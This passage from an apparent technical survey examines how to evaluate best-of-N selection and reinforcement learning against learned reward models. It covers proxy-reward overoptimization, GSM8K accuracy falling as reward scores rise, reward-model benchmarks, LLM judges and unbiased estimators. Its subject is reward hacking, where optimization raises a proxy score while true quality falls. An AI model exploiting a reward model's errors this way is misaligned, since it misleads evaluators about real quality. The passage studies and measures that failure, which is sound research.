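Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score has gained half as much as it would have if it had kept rising at its initial slope. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000, so the evidence for it goes beyond a good fit. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up under more optimization.

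Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of divergence, but reinforcement learning initially had a lower gold score at a given proxy score and later reached a higher peak. The same increase in proxy score therefore corresponded to a slightly different change in gold score depending on which method produced it.

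A trained policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so using a better policy did not protect against the proxy's errors. Adding a KL penalty in training did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence and had an effect similar to stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

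Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-N part in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their theory, the largest possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln D,\;K\}},$$

where D is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Beyond a divergence of about ln D, the data can't support further improvement, and more optimization risks fitting errors.

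As the number of comparisons, D, increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose in line with the square root of ln D, as the theory predicts (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy). The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to D or to its square root. Growth in proportion to ln D fits the smallest proxy almost as well (R² of 0.990), but the results for larger proxies fit the theory better. Either way, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the peak only a little.

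In both experiments the gold standard is itself a reward model, so it may share errors with the proxies, and it can't reveal cases where the labels fail to reflect what people want. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

### Rising scores and falling accuracy on GSM8K

Mathematics problems don't need a gold model, because a program can check the final answer. Schweisthal and colleagues took the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and sampled 512 answers to each from three language models. They scored the same answers with two small reward models, OASST-RM-2.1 (1.4 billion parameters) and a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7 billion). The table shows how accuracy changed from bo1 to bo256, in percentage points.

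| Answering model | Selected by OASST | Selected by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

The OASST score of the selected answers rose with N for all three models. For Gemma, however, accuracy at some smaller budget was at least 4.84 points higher than at best-of-256. For Qwen, no tested budget gave higher accuracy than a single answer, so an evaluator who chose N by the score would have generated 256 answers and got lower accuracy than with one.

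The half-point loss for Llama could be chance. Schweisthal and colleagues treat accuracy on the test set as exact, but if the change in accuracy varies between problems with a standard deviation of only 0.2, the standard error for a new set of 1,319 problems is 0.55 points. The difference between the two columns is far too large to be chance. Both reward models scored the same answers, yet Gemma gained 24 points of accuracy with one and four with the other.

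Yu and colleagues saw larger declines with an OASST reward model and answers from Llama-3.2-3B. In addition to the drop on grade-school problems already described, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Many of those tasks are multiple choice, where guessing would score higher than 1.7%, so the selected answers were apparently mostly of a type that the grader almost always rejects.

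The two experiments also differ on which reward model is better. Yu and colleagues found OASST more accurate on GSM8K than two Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, but Schweisthal and colleagues found the 1.7-billion-parameter version much better than OASST. Results for one reward model evidently don't carry over to others in the same family.

### Is best-of-N a poor way to use a reward model?

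Two theory papers, both co-written by Adam Block, differ on whether these failures count against best-of-N itself or only against choosing N badly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) argues that best-of-N is suboptimal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that it is close to optimal under assumptions nearer to practice, and states that the two papers' theorems don't contradict each other.

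| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of performance | Expected true reward | Win rate against the base policy's answers |
| Reward-model error | Mean squared error on the base policy's answers | Rate of disagreement with the true ranking on pairs of those answers |
| Distance from a better policy | Average probability ratio (coverage) | Probability in excess of k times the base policy's |
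| Best-of-N with the best N | Optimal only under strict coverage | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with N too large | Quality degrades | Quality degrades |

Huang and colleagues compare the selected answer with those of some better policy π\*. Coverage measures how much more likely π\* makes its answers than the base policy does:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

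If π\* draws only from the best 1% of the base policy's answers, C is 100. They prove that every selection method falls short of π\* in some cases by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$, where ε² is the mean squared error. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.25, a quarter of the range if true rewards run from 0 to 1. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N can match the bound when π\* makes no answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the base policy does. When only the average ratio of the two probabilities is limited, best-of-N can do worse, but a more elaborate method that penalizes unlikely answers still matches the bound.

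Sriraman and Block object to the measures. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves each selected answer unchanged but alters the squared error. Developers also fit most reward models to comparisons, so it is doubtful whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ranking. They use win rates instead, and bound the shortfall by a constant times

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\,L+\mathcal{E}_{N/L}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad L=\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}},$$

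where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ is the rate of disagreement on pairs and $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the probability that π\* gives to answers beyond k times what the base policy gives them. The first term grows with N because selection can make a rare, overrated answer up to N times as likely. The second shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as those of π\*. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

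The choice between expected reward and win rate depends on how much rare, extremely good answers should count. If one answer in 1,000 is worth a hundred times the rest, missing it greatly lowers expected reward but barely lowers win rate, because an answer at the 99th percentile already beats 99% of the others. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and so do the two papers. Win rate seems the better measure for a chat assistant, and expected reward for a search where one exceptional result makes up for all the others. Sriraman and Block add that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with a tuned N mostly did better than the elaborate method or needed fewer samples.

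Neither result gives much assurance about an actual curve. For the earlier example of a π\* that draws from the best 1% of answers, the second term vanishes once N/L reaches 100, and at that N the first term is $100\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}L^2$. If the constant is near 1, reducing this to 0.13 requires a reward model that misorders only about one pair in 100,000. Both papers also assume that the reward model is accurate on the base policy's typical answers, which is harder to defend after that policy has been trained against the same reward model. And "the best N" is the N that gives the highest true quality, so nobody can find it from the reward curve.

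### The case for the reward curve

The curve measures what training was supposed to improve. A new method that doesn't raise the reward on held-out prompts has failed at its task, and an evaluator can see this without studying answer quality. If the reward rises but quality doesn't, the problem is the reward model, and a better optimizer won't fix it. An evaluator who measured only quality couldn't distinguish these two failures. The reward is therefore a reasonable primary measure for a paper about training algorithms, such as the one by Li and colleagues.

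Scoring 64,000 answers with a reward model also takes no human labor. Having people judge only the selected answers, at nine budgets for two policies on 250 prompts, would require up to 4,500 judgments. Automatic scoring makes it practical to score enough answers to estimate the reward curves precisely and detect a half-point gap between methods.

Some reward models track quality over the range of N that people use. With the Skywork model, all three answering models in the GSM8K experiment were more accurate at bo256 than at bo1. Even the normal model with a correlation of 0.5 gives the right sign for the difference between two policies if the reward model is equally informative about both. The curve is least trustworthy when nobody has checked the reward model on similar prompts, or when N is larger than any value at which it has been checked.

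### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the results?

A developer might pick a reward model with a high benchmark score, hoping that its higher rewards will mean better answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

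In a test of whether benchmark scores predict best-of-16 performance, each of 113 reward models selected from 16 answers per prompt, sampled from one model on seven standard evaluations. The correlation between benchmark score and the average performance of the selected answers was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones for best-of-16. It is weaker evidence for choosing among the top few, because a correlation over such a wide range can be high even when the order at the top is mostly noise. The evidence also doesn't extend to best-of-256, where the selected answer is on average at the 99.6th percentile by reward. The benchmark's wrong answers come from a fixed collection, so they can't include the particular errors that appear when hundreds of answers are sampled from a new policy.

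Benchmark scores predict the results of training less well. Malik and colleagues trained a model with PPO against 17 different reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but policies trained with reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark performed about equally well. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. It also dropped when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

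In a later comparison, the judge that scored higher on a fixed test also worked better as a training reward. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested judges that decide whether an answer to a science question meets each item on a list of criteria. A small classifier reading the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.835 on the fixed test, against 0.609 for an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. Used as the reward for GRPO, the small judge raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, and the large one raised it to 0.594. But with only two judges, the test and the training results would rank them the same way half the time by chance. The fixed test also counts GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and Xie and colleagues had trained the small judge to predict those verdicts. This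 gives the small judge an advantage on the test that may not reflect better judgment.

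## How can true quality be measured alongside the curve?

A second curve can show whether higher rewards come with better answers. The reward model still picks the best of N answers, but the evaluator rates each pick with a separate measure of quality and plots the average rating against N, next to the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the ratings level off or fall, choosing from more answers has stopped improving the answers picked.

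If ratings are free, the evaluator can rate every answer in the pool and average the ratings with the all-subsets weights. If they are expensive, nested sets reduce the number needed. For each prompt, the evaluator puts the answers in random order and takes the first answer, the highest-reward answer of the first two, the highest-reward answer of the first four, and so on up to 256 answers. Each doubling replaces the winner half the time, so nine budgets need about five ratings per prompt on average. With 250 prompts and two policies, that is about 2,500 ratings.

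The intervals come from the same paired prompt bootstrap, where each draw of a prompt includes both policies' rewards and ratings at every N. The bootstrap gives an interval for the quality gap at each budget and another for the change in a single policy's quality between two budgets, which is the right test of whether quality has fallen. These intervals will usually be wide. If two policies are each correct half the time, independently, one rated answer per prompt on 250 prompts gives a margin of about nine percentage points either way on the quality gap.

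### Exact checks, people, LLM judges and other reward models

A good rater makes errors unrelated to the reward model's. The table runs from the most independent option to the least.

| Rater | Errors shared with the reward model | Cost per answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check by a program | Very few | Almost nothing | Covers only what a program can verify |
| Human ratings | Some, such as a taste for long answers | High | Slow, and people disagree |
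| LLM judge | Unknown, often many | Low | Sensitive to the order and style of answers |
| Second reward model | Probably the most | Very low | Often learned from similar data |

Exact checks are useful beyond mathematics. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,887 checkable constraints, such as required phrases and paragraph counts, from about 5,000 instruction prompts. They also chose 100 such prompts for which the answers differed in which constraints they met, and used a reward based on an LLM's judgments to rank 16 answers to each. The top-ranked answer met every constraint only 48% of the time.

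Correctness is only part of what people want. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, from 2024, tested reward models on 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all marked correct or incorrect. LMArena then trained a copy of one model with each of nine of these reward models and collected 12,190 votes on its site, where visitors choose between anonymous models. InternLM2-20B-Reward ranked second of the nine at picking correct answers, but voters gave the copy trained with it a rating of 1173, against 1178 for the original model.

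Human votes have their own biases. In the same benchmark, a baseline that favors longer answers agreed with voters on 59.8% of hard prompts, more often than five of the trained reward models did. It scored 46% at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which is worse than guessing. A reward model trained on quick votes can learn to favor longer answers, and quick votes on the answers it selects then won't reveal the bias. Asking people to check whether answers are accurate and follow the instructions before choosing should help.

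The evidence on LLM judges is mixed. Xie and colleagues audited GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 answers by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. They also agreed with GPT-4o about which of two answers was better in 96% of 50 pairs. But their dataset deliberately includes very good and very bad answers, which makes many pairs easier to judge than two best-of-128 winners. The disagreements were mostly about completeness, specificity and clarity, which are the qualities likely to separate two good answers.

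### Why a second reward model can repeat the first one's errors

If labelers tend to choose longer answers, two reward models trained on their choices will both learn to reward length. The second model will then give high scores to the long answers the first one picks, whether or not they are good.

Suppose both scores are quality plus an error, and the two errors have correlation r. Take the earlier normal example, in which quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward has one of 2. Selecting the best of 256 with the first model raises quality by 1.41 points on average, and it raises the second model's score by

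$$1.41\,(1+3r).$$

If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second score rises by 1.41, exactly the real gain, even though the second model is just as inaccurate as the first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score rises by 3.53, two and a half times the real gain. An evaluator should therefore prefer a mediocre rater whose errors are unrelated to the first model's over a better rater that shares them.

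The Qwen3-8B robustness check by Li and colleagues doesn't provide this kind of independent evaluation, because the reward model that scored the new policies was also used to train them. It also belongs to the same Skywork-Reward-V2 family as the original reward model.

Weng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using the reward model from Li and colleagues' main experiment. The trained model's writing score, assigned by GPT-4.1, rose by 8.3 points. On two instruction-following tests graded by a program, its score fell by 1.0 on IFEval and rose by 4.5 on IFBench. An evaluator who used only one of these three measures could have reported a large gain, a modest gain or a slight loss, depending on which one.

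### The judge check on TEA

Li and colleagues also used an LLM judge, DeepSeek-v4 Pro. For each prompt, they showed it one selected answer from each of the two policies, in random order, and asked it to choose the better one. They instructed it to prioritize correctness, instruction following, completeness, clarity and safety rather than length. The table compares the judge's choices at bo128 with the reward scores. The intervals treat the 250 prompts as independent.

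| TEA compared with | TEA's reward lead | Prompts won by reward | Prompts won with the judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.57 | 78.4% | 60.8% (152–98) | 55 to 67% |
| BoN-max second | 1.21 | 70.4% | 58.0% (145–105) | 52 to 64% |
| GRPO-Z | 0.59 | 62.8% | 54.4% (136–114) | 48 to 61% |
| GRPO, HH-helpful prompts | 1.82 | 67.2% | 59.6% (149–101) | 54 to 66% |
| GRPO, Qwen3-8B reward model | 0.25 | 58.8% | 63.2% (158–92) | 57 to 69% |
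| GRPO, Qwen3-4B policy | 3.54 | 72.8% | 57.6% (144–106) | 51 to 64% |

The judge result supports TEA over plain GRPO, but it is compatible with no difference between TEA and GRPO-Z, the normalized version. If TEA's true win rate against GRPO-Z were 54.4%, an evaluator would need about 1,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A larger reward lead didn't reliably come with a larger margin from the judge. In the first three rows, both measures rank the baselines in the same order. But the judge favored TEA most often with the Qwen3-8B reward model, where TEA won the fewest prompts by reward, and less often with the Qwen3-4B policy, where the reward lead was largest. The gap between those two judge results is small enough to be due to chance.

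Li and colleagues point out that the judge favors TEA in all 16 of their comparisons, but the comparisons overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent tests would be. One repeats the main comparison with GRPO, six involve the same TEA policy, and all but the HH-helpful one seem to use the same 250 prompts. The HH-helpful result is the best second test because its prompts are different.

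TEA wins 78.4% of prompts by reward but only 60.8% with the judge, partly because the two rates compare different things. With 256 answers per prompt, the reward comparison at bo128 averages the rewards of the best answers from two groups of 128 for each policy, while the judge compares only one answer from each. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, so the policy that is better on a prompt wins it more often.

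This can't be the whole explanation. At bo512, Li and colleagues had only one group of 512 answers per prompt, so the reward model and the judge should have compared the same two answers. TEA won on 69.6% of prompts by reward and 58.0% with the judge. That difference would appear if the judge agreed with the reward model about 70% of the time, both when TEA had the higher reward and when the other policy did. The disagreements could be the judge's mistakes or the reward model's. Running the judge on each pair in both orders would at least show how often its verdict changes.

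The check compares two policies at the same N, so it also doesn't show how quality changes with N. If both policies got worse between bo16 and bo512, TEA's win rate could stay the same. To draw a quality curve, the evaluator can compare every selected answer with one fixed reference answer to the same prompt, such as a single answer from the starting model, and plot the win rate against N.

### People and judges on the same pairs

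Li and colleagues collected no human ratings. Weng and colleagues collected some, but for a different policy, a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning with their own reward. They used 50 prompts from each of three open-ended benchmarks and took one answer per prompt from each version of the model, without best-of-N selection. Four LLM judges and three non-expert human annotators compared the anonymous pairs.

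| Majority verdict on 150 pairs | Trained model better | Tie | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four LLM judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |

People called far more pairs a tie than the judges did. Among the pairs that weren't ties, people preferred the trained model 85% of the time, and the judges preferred it 83% of the time. Weng and colleagues describe the study as a small diagnostic check, and they don't report how often people and judges agreed on individual pairs.

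Ties also arose differently for people and LLM judges. People chose "tie" themselves, while each LLM judge saw every pair in both orders, and a preference that flipped with the order counted as a tie.

A forced choice like DeepSeek's allows no ties, so the win rate includes pairs that people might call equal. Suppose people would call 40% of the pairs comparing TEA with GRPO ties, and the judge split those evenly. TEA's 60.8% win rate would then mean that its answer was clearly better on about 41% of prompts and clearly worse on about 19%.

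The judge's independence is also a concern. A Qwen3.5 model supplied most of the training reward, and Qwen3.5-397B, a judge from the same family, gave the trained model its highest win rate, 62.0%, compared with 56.7% to 60.0% from the other three judges. The difference is only a few pairs and may well be chance, but a judge from an unrelated family would remove the doubt. Agreement on single answers also doesn't guarantee agreement on the best of 256.

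### When a noisy judge both selects and scores

Most reward models give an answer the same score every time, but an LLM judge often doesn't because it samples its output. If such a judge also selects the best answer, it tends to pick one that got a high score by chance, so reporting that score overstates the answer's quality. With 16 equally good answers and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is on average 1.77 points too high.

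*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) avoids this by evaluating each winner only with scores that weren't used to select it. Suppose a judge scores two answers three times each, giving answer A 9, 5 and 4, and answer B 5, 6 and 6. The Holdout estimator selects a winner using two of each answer's scores, evaluates it with its third, and repeats the process so that each score is held out once.

| Scores used to select | A's average | B's average | Winner | Winner's remaining score |
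|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 7.0 | 5.5 | A | 4 |
| Second and third | 4.5 | 6.0 | B | 5 |
| Third and first | 6.5 | 5.5 | A | 5 |

The estimate is the average of the last column, 4.67. Reusing all three scores would select A and report its average, 6. In the estimate, A's lucky 9 helps it win twice but is left out of its value both times. When there are more than N answers, the estimator also averages over all subsets of N answers, using the same weights as before.

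The estimate of 4.67 is below both answers' averages, which shows that the estimate for one prompt can be far from the true value. Over many prompts, these errors average out if the judge's scores are independent and their distribution doesn't drift. The result applies to a system that selects with two scores per answer, as each row of the table does. Shah and Li prove that K scores per answer allow an unbiased estimate for a system that selects with J scores only if J is less than K. The proof uses the same polynomial argument as the limit on budgets larger than the pool. With right-or-wrong scores, the target has degree J + 1 in each answer's chance of passing, while the expected value of any estimate from K scores has degree at most K.

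Scoring each answer more times doesn't always improve selection. Shah and Li give an example with two answers worth 0 and 0.5 and noise of plus or minus 1. Selecting with one score per answer gives an expected value of 0.375, while selecting with two gives 0.344.

Avoiding bias can increase the mean squared error. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and selection uses all but one of the K scores, the unbiased estimator's worst-case mean squared error shrinks like σ²/√K, while a biased estimator can achieve σ²/K. For two equally good answers with 16 scores each, Shah and Li's formulas give a mean squared error of 0.118σ² for Holdout and 0.063σ² for reporting the higher average.

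For a reward curve, Holdout is still the better choice in this example. Averaging over prompts reduces Holdout's noise but not the simple estimate's bias of 0.14σ, so Holdout becomes the more accurate of the two with as few as four prompts. The simple estimate's bias would partly cancel in a comparison of two policies, but only if the judge were similarly noisy on both.

Rotating the scores reduces error more when the selector uses just one score. In a simulation with eight answers, four scores per answer, and true values between 0.2 and 0.8, measuring quality with the same score used for selection gave a typical error of 0.845, more than the whole range of true values. Rotating the scores reduced the typical error to 0.240.

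Shah and Li's experiments all use synthetic scores, and real judges may break the independence assumption. A judge that misreads an answer once will probably misread it again, so the held-out score would share the error. In their stress test, with true values between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.1 between scores of the same answer made the estimate 0.04 too high, and a correlation of 0.8 made it 0.24 too high. Held-out scores correct for lucky scores but not for a judge's consistent biases, so an independent rater is still necessary.

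An evaluator who can still call the judge can more simply select the winner with all the available scores and then score it once more. This gives an unbiased estimate for the system actually in use. In the same simulation, selecting with one score and using the remaining judge calls on the winner gave about 20% less variance than Holdout for the same total number of judge calls, not counting the compute needed to generate answers. Holdout is most useful when the scores already exist.

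### One true label per prompt

A company may have logs with one answer and one user reaction per prompt, where each answer is an ordinary draw from the policy. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to combine these logs with the reward model and some extra unlabeled answers to estimate how good the best of N answers would have been.

First, each answer gets a weight based on its reward's rank among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N selection makes answers at percentile u (as a fraction) $N u^{N-1}$ times as common, and this factor is the weight. At N = 8, an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 7.5, and a median answer gets 0.06. At N = 256, an answer at the 99th percentile gets about 20, and one at the 95th gets 0.0005.

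The evaluator doesn't know u, but can estimate the weight by sampling M more answers to the prompt and counting how many score lower. If L of them do and there are no ties, the estimate is

$$\hat w=N\,\binom{L}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N-1}.$$

This is unbiased whenever M is at least N − 1, so averaging the true labels with these weights gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-N quality. The estimate is very noisy at large N because nearly all the weight falls on a few prompts whose logged answer happened to be excellent. By the usual effective-sample-size formula, 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 234 direct ratings of selected answers at N = 8, and about eight at N = 256.

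The second ingredient reduces the noise. A cheap predictor, such as an LLM judge, estimates the quality of every answer, including the unlabeled ones. For each prompt, Schweisthal and colleagues compute

$$\hat v+\hat w\,(y-\hat q),$$

where $\hat v$ is the predicted quality of the best-of-N winner averaged over subsets of the pool, y is the true label, and $\hat q$ is the prediction for the labeled answer. Suppose $\hat v$ is 0.8, the weight is 3 and $\hat q$ is 0.6. A correct answer gives 0.8 + 3(0.4) = 2.0, and a wrong one gives 0.8 − 3(0.6) = −1.0. If such answers really are correct 60% of the time, the average is 0.8, so the correction cancels out. If the predictor is too optimistic, the correction is negative on average and removes the error.

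Statisticians call such estimators doubly robust because, in general, they tolerate errors in either the weights or the predictions. Here the extra samples make the weights accurate enough that only the predictions can be badly wrong.

In a synthetic test with a deliberately poor predictor, the nominal 95% doubly robust intervals covered the true value 94.7% of the time at N = 8 and 94.0% at N = 256. The predictor alone gave very narrow intervals that never covered the true value. The doubly robust intervals were 0.052 wide at N = 8 but 0.455 wide at N = 256. Getting the N = 8 width at N = 256 would take about 77 times as many labeled prompts.

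A better predictor helps a lot. On GSM8K, intervals from weighting alone were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones at N = 256. In the synthetic test, the weighting-only intervals were slightly narrower, at 0.377, but contained the true value only 88.7% of the time.

The method needs labels on answers from the policy under evaluation. We can't measure a newly trained model's quality from an old model's logs, so comparing TEA with GRPO this way would require labeled answers from both.

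### Which design suits which labeling budget?

The choice depends on how many labels the evaluator can get, and on whether the evaluator can choose which answers to label.

| Labels available | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Unlimited, from an exact check | Rate every answer in the pool and plot quality at every N |
| A few thousand judge calls | Rate nested winners at each budget, with a judge unrelated to the reward model |
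| A few hundred human ratings | Compare both policies' winners at the N that users will get, allowing ties |
| One logged label per prompt | Use the doubly robust estimator, and keep to small N unless there are many prompts |
| Repeated scores from a noisy judge that also selects | Score the winner again, or use Holdout if no new scores are possible |

When evaluators can choose which answers to label, it is better to label the selected ones, because a direct rating of a best-of-256 winner has a weight of 1 and avoids the extreme weights. With 250 prompts, one human comparison per prompt gives a margin of about six percentage points on the win rate. That margin is small enough to confirm a result like TEA's against GRPO, but not its result against GRPO-Z.

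An evaluator can also combine human and judge ratings. The judge rates all the winners, people rate a random subset, and the evaluator adds the average human-minus-judge difference on that subset to the judge's overall average. Suppose human ratings of 250 winners would have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the differences between human and judge ratings would have a standard deviation of 0.5. Fifty human ratings alone give a standard error of 0.14, and combining them with the judge's ratings lowers it to about 0.09. Without the judge, people would have to rate about 125 winners to get the same precision.
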